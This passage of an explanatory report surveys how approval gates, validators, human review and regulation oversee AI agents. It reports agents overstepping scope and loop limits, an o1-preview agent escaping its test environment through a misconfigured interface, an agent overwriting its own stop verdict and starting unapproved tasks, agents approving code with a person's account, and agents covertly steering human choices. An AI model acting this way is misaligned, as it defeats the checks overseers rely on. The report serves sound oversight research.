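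Rest is the clearest example of a human remedy that doesn't carry over to agents. The nearest equivalent is to return the agent to its state just before the mistake. Wang and colleagues judged, without rerunning the agents, that this would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failures they studied. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the agent would have restarted with the fault still in place.

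## What happens when AI agents work behind gates?

In the vendor experiment, the receiving agent acknowledged that approval was missing and asked to send the summary anyway. The restriction was an instructed gate, a sentence in the agent's instructions such as "do not send this before the security review", so it worked only if the agent chose to follow it. An enforced gate is software that keeps the sending tool switched off until someone records the approval.

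Instructions change what agents do, but agents can still break them. Abdo and Brom (2026) report in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* that Qu and colleagues tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on 76 paired tasks using the model GLM-4.6. The agent went beyond the request in 17.1 per cent of runs when the prompt didn't list what was authorised and what was out of scope, and in none when it did. Abdo and Brom also cite a study of agents working in loops whose limits appeared only in the prompt, where one loop reached 67 rounds against a limit of 30. In the conceptual paper *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) argue that prompting makes a violation less likely but can't prevent one.

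### From silent failures to visible stalls

*Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (Prifti, De Meo and Provetti, 2026) presents a system of enforced gates for software development. Before a task can run, several validators, which may be ordinary code or language models, each answer "pass", "warn" or "blocker". If enough of them pass the task, the system issues a signed, single-use token. The tool that runs the task requires this token, and the agent can't make one itself. A warning sends the work back for a limited number of repairs. A blocker, or a repair that keeps failing, halts the work until a person decides what to do.

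Work behind such gates can be correct, fail silently with a defect that nobody notices, or stall while it waits for a person. Prifti and colleagues calculate how enforcement changes the odds of these outcomes. Suppose a job has five stages and the agent has a 10 per cent chance of introducing a defect at each. They assume that an agent with only instructed gates catches none of its own defects, so 41 per cent of jobs fail silently (1 − 0.9⁵).

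If three validators at enforced gates each miss 20 per cent of defects and one repair in ten fails, the outcome depends on whether the validators miss the same defects. The table's figures come from the paper's formulas, and those for enforced gates are upper limits.

| Gates | Silent failures | Stalls |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | 41% | 0% |
| Enforced, validators err independently | 0.4% | 5.0% |
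| Enforced, validators share a blind spot 30% of the time | 3.3% | 4.7% |
| Enforced, validators always share a blind spot | 10% | 4.0% |

The 41 per cent figure depends on the assumption that the five stages fail independently. If the same difficult jobs went wrong at every stage, as few as 10 per cent of jobs would contain a defect. The other assumption, that instructed gates catch nothing, also makes enforcement look better. If the agent's own checks caught half its defects, 23 per cent of jobs would fail silently. Enforcement still does better in most of these cases, but the size of its advantage depends on invented inputs.

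The table also leaves out good work that the gates stop by mistake. In a simulation with three validators that were right only half the time, a rule requiring them all to agree refused 87.6 per cent of good tasks. A single faulty validator that always returns "blocker" halts everything. Prifti and colleagues accept this because people can see a stall and find the validator responsible, whereas a silent failure gives them nothing to investigate.

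They also prove that an agent can't skip a step, provided it can't forge a token or reach a tool outside the system. The second condition can fail in practice. In one hacking test they cite, an agent running OpenAI's o1-preview found a misconfigured interface and used it to inspect and restart the broken test environment from outside.

Prifti and colleagues tested advisory gates on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs with hidden tests for the repairs. They did not use blocking gates here because the benchmark counts a stall as a failure. They told one group of agents to make the smallest change that would fix the bug. For another group, a validator checked each repair against the same rule and sent sprawling ones back. In the largest run, with 191 bugs, agents fixed 50.3 per cent without the instruction, the same share with the instruction alone, and 67.0 per cent with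 the validator.

The paper's summary gives the gain as 14 to 22 percentage points, but in one of the four runs the gain over agents with no instruction was only 9.5 points, which could be due to chance. A simple program that checked and returned repairs, without tokens, did about as well as the full system (59.7 against 60.7 per cent when the researchers rescored the largest run). The improvement therefore came from checking and retrying, and making the check impossible to skip added nothing this benchmark could measure. With a much weaker model, the validator produced no significant gain because the agent couldn't turn the criticism into a working repair.

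### When the agent decides whether a gate applies

Abdo and Brom studied a workflow they had designed, made almost entirely of instructed gates. They used it in September and October 2026 for nine pieces of work in seven projects, including a Fortran program, books and their own paper. The user approves a specification, a plan and a task list before Claude Code begins. A main agent then gives each task to a separate agent, which may change only the files listed for that task. After each block of tasks, the main agent compares the project folder with an earlier inventory and must stop if it finds an undeclared change.

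The logs contain 247 of these checks. The main agent flagged undeclared changes in 11 and stopped work in four. Six of the 11 came from software that synchronises files with the cloud, three from the main agent acting on Abdo and Brom's requests, and one from a test that rebuilt some files. Only the remaining one came from an agent carrying out a task, and the check stopped that work. The true number of undeclared changes is higher, since Abdo and Brom found others in checks that the main agent had recorded as clean.

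In one case, the main agent logged a stop verdict on its own check and seconds later ran a script to change it to a pass. The script edited the wrong row, so the stop stayed in the log, but the work continued. An enforced gate would have kept the agent from continuing, and separation of duties would have kept it from editing the verdict.

Some of the trouble arose because the rules had no procedure for amending the task list once work had started, although the authors often wanted changes. Main agents improvised numbered amendments, which the authors approved, but the authors also made requests that bypassed this process. On one occasion the main agent asked whether to replace the figures in a book chapter, got an unclear answer, treated it as consent and added four tasks. A reviewing agent pointed out that nobody had approved them. The main agent edited the tasks and started them within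 two minutes, and the authors later ordered it to undo the result. Chemical plants have long had a procedure for such changes. Abdo and Brom suggest a similar one for agents, in which the user approves an amendment task that the check would then require, but they have not tested it.

The study had no comparison without gates, so it can't show what the gates prevented. Its authors were the workflow's only users, and Claude Code analysed logs it had written. The study is good evidence that an agent can override a gate it was instructed to follow, but weak evidence of how often agents in general do so.

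Enforcement also fails if the agent can give the approval itself. Abdo and Brom cite a study of a financial technology company whose software required someone other than the author to approve each change, but didn't check that a person had given the approval. Of the 263 changes merged after the rule took effect, 71 were approved only by an agent using the technical lead's account.

### What a gate can see

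An enforced gate can also stop the wrong work. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) tested gates on tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop. The agents can change a database, for example by cancelling a booking, but a written policy forbids some changes. Without gates, agents made a change in 11.1 per cent of 540 conversations where they should have made none. The rate was 19.3 per cent for the airline and 0.8 per cent for the shop.

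Im then ran the same tasks with three sets of gates, for 2,160 conversations in all. In the first set, a second model checked the evidence before each change, but the change went ahead whatever the checker found. In the second, the checker could send a change back for correction up to twice, after which the change went ahead anyway. In the third, the checker could block the change and end the conversation.

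Even the blocking gates did not significantly reduce forbidden changes. The best result was for the smaller of two models on airline tasks, where 11 matched pairs of conversations had a forbidden change only without gates, and four only with them. On shop tasks with the larger model, 17 conversations succeeded only without gates, and four only with them. After allowing for the study's eight comparisons, both differences could be due to chance.

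Im traced two of the shop's failures to the gate. To save space, the checker received only the first 800 characters of each message. In one conversation, the order's status began at character 950. The checker rejected a valid change five times, mostly because it could not confirm the status, and the gate then blocked the change. In the other, the shortened record left out the messages in which the customer had proved their identity, and the agent gave up after three rejections.

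This defect probably did more damage in the shop than in the airline, because 59.4 per cent of the results from the agents' tools exceeded 800 characters in the shop, compared with 27.5 per cent in the airline. Im did not measure how many failures the defect caused or repeat the experiment with the full record, so the study doesn't show how well the gates would work without it. The agents also used GPT-4.1 models from 2025, and current models may behave differently.

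Sometimes the evidence provided is not enough for even a capable reviewer to make the right decision. In *The Last Human Gate*, Canale (2026) constructed two versions of a project with identical text in all 26 Word documents. A separate data file showed that the checks on a supplier were complete in one version, which deserved approval, but incomplete in the other, which had to go back for more work. Nobody who read only the Word documents could have got both decisions right.

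People also have this problem when they rely on software to tell them what agents have done. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a healthcare platform that coding agents built for an operator with no formal training in software engineering. A separate agent reviewed each change, the operator tried it on a private copy, and nothing reached the live system without her approval. File permissions kept the agents away from live data.

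She could judge whether a page or a scheduling workflow did what she wanted, but not whether a backup was usable or an audit had finished, and the clearest failures occurred where she couldn't check. Several monitors confirmed that steps in making a backup had taken place, but not that a usable backup existed. The valve light at Three Mile Island misled operators in the same way. An audit stopped running without reporting a failure. A report left checks that returned no result out of its pass rate. In the worst incident, a monitor wrongly classified long-running work as failed and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the business.

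The operator began checking her tests by recreating a fault to see whether the test would fail, which is a sensible precaution and takes little effort. The incidents are also a reason to let a new monitor report problems for a while before it is allowed to fix them. Ferris and Bonilla studied one operator through two interviews and six months of records, so they can't say how common such failures are.

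### Rules in code and reviews by agents

Ordinary code may check a gate better than an agent can when someone can state the gate's conditions exactly. Canale generated 300 fictional company projects and sent each through five or six reviews, such as purchasing, legal and security. To pass a gate, a reviewer had to reach the right decision, list the right problems and actions, quote the supporting evidence and stay within its authority. A route was complete if every gate for the project was passed.

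| Reviewer | Gates passed | Complete routes |
|---|---|---|
| Coded rules | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.0% | 76.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.3% | 42.3% |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 74.2% | 24.7% |

The perfect score is less impressive because the same program supplied the projects, the policy and the correct answers. The coded rules also received their facts in a structured form. In a real company, someone would first have to extract those facts from contracts and diagrams. Agents may be most useful for that extraction, which Canale's comparison doesn't test.

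Gemini reached the right decision at every gate, and all its failures were in how it quoted evidence. Gemini's share of complete routes rose to 95 per cent when Canale accepted quotations that differed only in the order of fields or the format of numbers. The other two models made some serious mistakes. Luna approved a legal review although a data-processing agreement was missing. DeepSeek had to submit a final answer and entered an approval as a placeholder, but a conflict between network addresses required a refusal.

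Enforcement mattered even for the best model. Gemini submitted 864 requests for conditional approval, and the software refused 466 of them, which kept the agent within its authority without relying on its own judgment of where that authority ended.

Im's study also supports using simple code for a narrow question. Human annotators confirmed 11 forbidden database changes in a sample of 120 conversations. A rule that compared whether a task called for a database change with whether one happened caught all 11. A language model that read the transcripts missed all 11, and a much stronger one, GPT-5.6 Sol, missed six. With the policy document in its prompt, Sol caught all 11 but also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that were entirely correct. The simple rule has drawbacks too, because someone must specify in advance which requests should lead to a change, and the rule doesn't check whether the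 agent made the right change.

### Human approval at volume

Many organisations put a person at the gate instead. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code's users approve 93 per cent of its requests for permission. Most of those requests may have been harmless, but a person who approves 13 requests out of 14 can easily slip into the habit that pilots developed with their checklists. Planting a few dummy requests that staff ought to reject would show whether this had happened.

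Experienced users often stop approving individual actions. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code proceed without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, and long-standing users in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, so at least some had switched from approving each step to watching the work. Similarly, Abdo and Brom, who had designed their own gates, told the agent to resume without asking at each step after one of their checks stopped the work.

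The amount of work to review has also grown. Ferris and Bonilla cite interviews in which one developer said that a week's code had grown from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000 after coding agents arrived. Another described a backlog of changes because agents produced code faster than people could review it. These are individual accounts, but they resemble what happened on railways and in factories, where the volume of work grew too large for personal supervision.

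Kaptein and colleagues add that a person who approves a single action may miss a problem created by a sequence of actions. Reading a confidential database can be acceptable, and so can emailing a customer, but an agent that reads the database and then emails a customer may be leaking data. The reviewer needs to see the earlier steps as well as the request, which makes each review slower.

Passing only the difficult cases to people saves less work than it seems to. In Canale's example, an agent handles 80 per cent of cases and people handle the other 20 per cent. If those harder cases took twice as long as average before the agent was introduced, they made up 40 per cent of the work. If they now take people 50 per cent longer because they have to reconstruct what the agent did, they take 60 per cent of the original hours.

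### Which 100 requests to examine

Suppose an agent makes 2,000 requests a day and one reviewer can examine 100 carefully, spending almost five minutes on each over an eight-hour day. Reviewing all 2,000 would leave about 14 seconds for each.

The remaining figures are also invented. Eighty of the day's requests are irreversible, such as payments or permanent deletions, and the other 1,920 are reversible. In each group, one request in 100 is harmful. A harmful irreversible request costs $20,000, and a harmful reversible one costs $100 to fix. A careful review catches 90 per cent of harmful requests, and a 14-second review catches 10 per cent. Without review, the expected loss is $17,920 a day, of which $16,000 comes from the irreversible requests.

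| What the reviewer does | Harmful requests stopped per day | Expected loss remaining per day |
|---|---|---|
| Looks at all 2,000 briefly | 2.0 | $16,128 |
| Examines a random 100 | 0.9 | $17,114 |
| Examines the 80 irreversible requests and a random 20 of the others | 0.9 | $3,502 |

Reviewing every request for 14 seconds stops the largest number of harmful requests but prevents only a tenth of the loss. It would have to catch about 80 per cent of harmful requests to do as well as reviewing only the irreversible ones, which also lets the other 1,900 requests go ahead without waiting for anyone.

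Random sampling prevents very little harm, but it is the best way to learn how often the agent goes wrong. Reviewing 100 random requests a day would find about 18 harmful ones in 20 working days, enough for a rough estimate of the overall rate. The 20 spare reviews a day in the last option would find only about four in the same time. They are still worth doing, because without them nobody would notice if reversible errors became much more common.

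This allocation depends on sorting the requests correctly. If the software mislabels a quarter of the irreversible requests as reversible, the reviewer sees only 60 of them and the remaining loss roughly doubles, to about $7,100 a day. The agent should not do the sorting, since it would then decide which of its own actions needed approval. A fixed list of tools that pay, delete, publish or send would be safer, although it would miss harm from a sequence of reversible steps. If the agent's work doubles, to 160 irreversible requests a day, the company will need a second reviewer, a cap on the agent's requests or a way to make more of its actions reversible.

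### Do better agents need fewer gates?

As agents make fewer errors, some gates will stop being worth their cost. Suppose the reviewer in the example costs $600 a day. Reviewing the irreversible requests pays for itself if more than about one in 2,400 is harmful. Below that rate, the company could save money by dropping the review, unless a law or a customer required it. Mistaken stops, like those in Im's shop, also matter more when the agent is nearly always right.

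It is hard to show that the agent has become that good. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one irreversible request in 2,400 is harmful, the company would need to see about 7,200 harmless ones in a row. At 80 requests a day, that takes 90 days, and the company may well have switched to a new model by then.

A good record at one step also doesn't establish competence at the next. Canale's agents passed far more individual gates than complete routes. Gemini's gap came mostly from the format of its quotations, so the weaker models and other studies are better evidence. In the ANCHOR benchmark, cited by Abdo and Brom, the best coding system satisfied 70.1 per cent of individual constraints but met every scored constraint in only 19.0 per cent of tasks. In Im's experiment, the agents that almost never made a forbidden change in the shop made one in about a fifth of the airline conversations.

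*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) proposes widening an agent's authority for one class of action at a time, without counting success in one class as evidence about another. Under this rule, a thousand good bug fixes would not justify letting an agent change customers' records. The rule will sometimes keep a gate in front of an agent that no longer needs it. That caution is hard to justify for reversible actions, since a company can let the agent proceed, sample the results and undo the mistakes. When an action is irreversible, the delay usually does less harm than a mistake that reveals the agent's limits.

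## Which checks and records do current rules require of delegated AI work?

Regulators may require a gate even for an agent that is good enough to work without one. As of late 2026, most of the binding requirements come from rules that predate AI agents. For example, when automated equipment performs a significant step in an American drug factory, the Code of Federal Regulations requires the batch record to name the person who checked that step. The same requirement would very likely apply if an agent performed the step. Most rules written specifically for AI are postponed, in draft or voluntary.

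### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024. Its most detailed duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications or decide who is creditworthy. An agent that repairs software usually falls outside this group. Most of the high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. GOLDAi's *Response to Consultation* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into other products. The delay took effect in July 2026, so these duties are law but do not apply yet.

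Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its life. The log must help people identify dangerous situations and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. Companies must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. This audit trail is less complete than a batch record, because the log generally doesn't have to show who accepted the system's output. The exception is systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, whose logs must name whoever verified the result.

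Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it behaves oddly, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. The company using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For most systems, this is closer to supervision than to a gate, because the system can act without anyone's approval.

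Remote identification is again the exception. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, though the law exempts police and border authorities in some cases. Separate verification matters a great deal, as the nurses' double-checks showed.

The Act also carries over the older practice of validating equipment before use. A provider must assess a high-risk system before selling it, and for most stand-alone kinds the provider does this itself. It must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change not planned for in the first assessment that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. If a system keeps learning in use, the provider can avoid a new assessment by describing the expected changes in advance. This exception depends on the provider being able to predict how the system will change, which is hard when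 the system is an agent that chooses its own steps.

### Drug manufacture and the draft Annex 22

European drug factories follow a guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP), whose Annex 11 covers computerised systems. In July 2025 the European Commission published a draft Annex 22 for AI. It is still a proposal, so Annex 11 and the ordinary rules on batch records continue to apply.

The draft is much stricter than the AI Act about what kind of system a factory may use. For critical work, which directly affects patients, product quality or the reliability of data, it allows only models that stop learning before use and always give the same output for the same input. It says that factories should not use generative AI or large language models for such work, which excludes most of the agents discussed so far. A language model could still help with less critical jobs, such as drafting a training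 document, if a qualified person took responsibility for the result.

Suppose a factory wants to use a camera and a model to find cracked vials. Someone who knows the inspection process must first describe and approve exactly what the model is for. The model must then perform at least as well as the process it replaces. If human inspectors catch 95 per cent of cracked vials, the model must catch at least 95 per cent in a test on vials that its developers did not use for training. The factory therefore has to measure how well its inspectors perform, which it may never have done. To separate duties, people who have seen the test data should not develop the model. Once the model is in use, staff must review any change to the model, the camera or the process and decide whether to test again. They must also watch for vials unlike those in the test.

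The ban on variable outputs makes this validation more informative. If a model misses a cracked vial, engineers can reproduce the mistake by showing it the same image, and a test result from January still applies to the model in June. But a consistent model can still be inaccurate. The model may also give a different answer to a slightly different image, which is why the draft strongly emphasizes choosing test data that represent real production.

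### Banks and their regulators

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities. Its June 2026 consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, sets out 12 practices for banks, insurers and other financial firms. First, the board and senior management should set the firm's approach to AI and oversee it. The firm should then define who is responsible for what, assess the risk of each use at the start and afterwards, and match human oversight to the risk and the system's autonomy. The FSB describes the practices as a menu, not an international standard, and following them doesn't relieve a firm of its duties under local law.

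The final version came out on 15 October 2026 and is firmer about agents. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval, which resembles McCallum's rule for slow trains. The FSB also dropped its earlier advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees". It now warns that agents don't reason like people and may interpret a goal in unexpected ways. The change is sensible, because a manager who thinks of an agent as a new recruit may trust it after a few weeks of good work, or assume it has common sense that it lacks.

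American bank regulators have said less. On 17 April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued new guidance on model risk. It replaced guidance from 2011 under which people independent of a model's developers were supposed to validate it. According to GOLDAi's submission to the FSB, a footnote in the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. Banks must instead determine the controls for them through their general risk management. The agencies plan to ask for information about how banks use AI.

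Despite the omission, regulators can still act against a bank if its agent breaks the law or leads it into unsafe practices. Accountability therefore stays with the institution, and the FSB places it with the board and senior managers in particular. Banks also seem to be keeping some decisions for people. GOLDAi cites an agent for investigating financial crime that the technology company FIS is developing with Anthropic and two banks. One of them, Amalgamated Bank, says that its human investigators will keep the authority to decide whether to report suspicious activity to the government.

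Longer-running agents will make such arrangements harder. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that JPMorgan planned to deploy agents in 2026 that could work alone for hours. The bank's chief analytics officer said that agents that run even longer were not ready because of security concerns. In its draft, the FSB accepted that people can't watch every decision in real time and suggested that firms may need other AI systems to help.

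GOLDAi's founder, Malka Sprung, objects that a second AI system can judge whether an agent is behaving well but can't give the agent the bank's authority to act. She proposes a separate layer of software that permits or refuses each important action and records the rules that applied, the facts it used, the bank's policy version and any human intervention, so that an auditor could rerun the decision. This is an enforced gate with something like a batch record, and it would leave much better evidence than a log of what the agent did. Sprung is seeking a patent on parts of the design and reports no comparison with other methods. The layer would also approve the wrong payment if an agent gave it a wrong fact, so somebody would still have to check the facts.

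### When the approved system changes

The older controls work best when the approved version is still the one in use. An agent can change without anyone at the company rewriting its code, because a supplier may update the model or a colleague may connect a new tool. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a warning in the FSB's final report that new tools or prompts can alter what agents do. The rules differ considerably in how they treat such changes.

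| Rule | Older controls it carries over | If the system gets a new model or tool |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Assessment before sale, named overseers, retained log | New assessment if the change is substantial |
| Draft Annex 22, critical work | Validation before use, independent testers, approval of changes | Staff decide whether to repeat the tests |
| FSB practices | Accountable owners, documented use, approval of risky actions | The firm reassesses the risk |
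| US model risk guidance | Validation of ordinary models, but not of agents | The bank's other procedures apply |

These rules help only if someone notices the change. Configuration control, which the Air Force adopted for its missiles, would help with that. If the approval lists the model version, the tools and the instructions, software can compare them with what is running and stop the agent when they differ. A bank that rents its model from a supplier also needs a contract that prevents silent updates, or at least requires notice of them.

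### Gates that developers set for themselves

The companies that build the most capable models have mostly written their own safety gates, so they can also remove them. Under a policy first published in 2023, Anthropic had committed to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a more capable model. It dropped this commitment in February 2026 and now makes no promise to pause when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

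This is a serious argument, since a pause by one company might not reduce the danger at all. But it was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise, and stopping has become more expensive since. Anthropic at least changed its rule in public, whereas NASA left the constraint on the shuttle's boosters in force and kept waiving it.

OpenAI proposed in September 2026 that a safety case should come before any further training of frontier models, the most capable ones. Its reason for caution is that nobody has yet worked out how to get safely to AI that fully builds its own successors. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that it did not yet know how to do this. A regulator decides whether to accept the safety case for a North Sea platform, but if an AI developer judges its own safety case, it also decides how strict the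 check is.

California's frontier AI law, S.B. 53, falls between a voluntary gate and an enforced one. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties if they don't. But developers can rewrite the framework, even to lower its standards, if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

Illinois will require annual independent audits of AI developers from 2028. A company may train and release several models between audits, so the audits don't delay any particular model. Their advantage is that managers can't cancel them when they are racing a competitor.

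Anthropic's argument against pausing alone is a good argument for gates that outsiders enforce, because no developer falls behind when a rule stops them all. But such a rule applies only as far as the law reaches, so a developer in another country could carry on. Outsiders also need to see enough to judge. Pistillo and colleagues say that most of the decisive evidence was redacted in the most extensive independent assessment of an AI company so far, the research organisation METR's assessment of Anthropic. A planned check on how much computing power went to safety work was dropped partway through.

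### Measuring who makes the decision

Pistillo and colleagues work at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation that worries about AI companies giving their own agents control of AI research. They call this delegation "Handoff", using the word more broadly than for a handoff between shifts. They separate doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions about it. In their account, senior people still make the most consequential go/no-go decisions, such as whether to start a large training run, release a model or weaken the monitoring of agents. Agents have more say in choosing what to study. In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment and people only set the direction.

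Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies report three things about go/no-go decisions:

- which decisions they reserve for people
- how often people reject proposals from agents that testers have deliberately made faulty
- every case in which an agent made a reserved decision anyway.

The list of decisions reserved for humans comes first because no one can tell whether a company has broken a limit it hasn't stated. Anthropic is considering whether to require human approval for certain decisions but has not said which. A company could also make itself look good by reserving very few decisions, so the paper suggests that a government body draw up a common list.

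The second measure tests whether people who sign off on AI work have used their own judgement. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86 per cent of the time, people chose the option their AI agent was secretly trying to promote. That figure overstates the agents' influence if many people would have chosen the same option anyway, but it is still a good reason to run the test. American airport security already runs a similar test by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto the screens of staff who check luggage.

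The test has less statistical power for decisions that a company rarely makes. If managers reject all ten faulty proposals in a year, the true rejection rate could be as low as 74 per cent (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Managers who expect a test may also read more carefully, and testers may plant faults that are easier to spot than real ones. Both would raise scores, so a poor score would be more informative than a good one.

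The third measure depends on the company discovering the breach and reporting it. Speed matters as well, because an agent keeps working until someone stops it. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed, its monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. The paper proposes measuring the whole time from the agent's action until people have dealt with it.

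Companies currently choose what to disclose about the work they delegate to AI, and each uses its own measures. Pistillo and colleagues want the American government to set a common standard, with independent assessors checking the reports. Apollo, whose proposal this is, already tests AI monitoring systems for Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could gain work from such a requirement. The proposal would only make companies reveal how much they have delegated, and the government would need a separate power to stop them from delegating.
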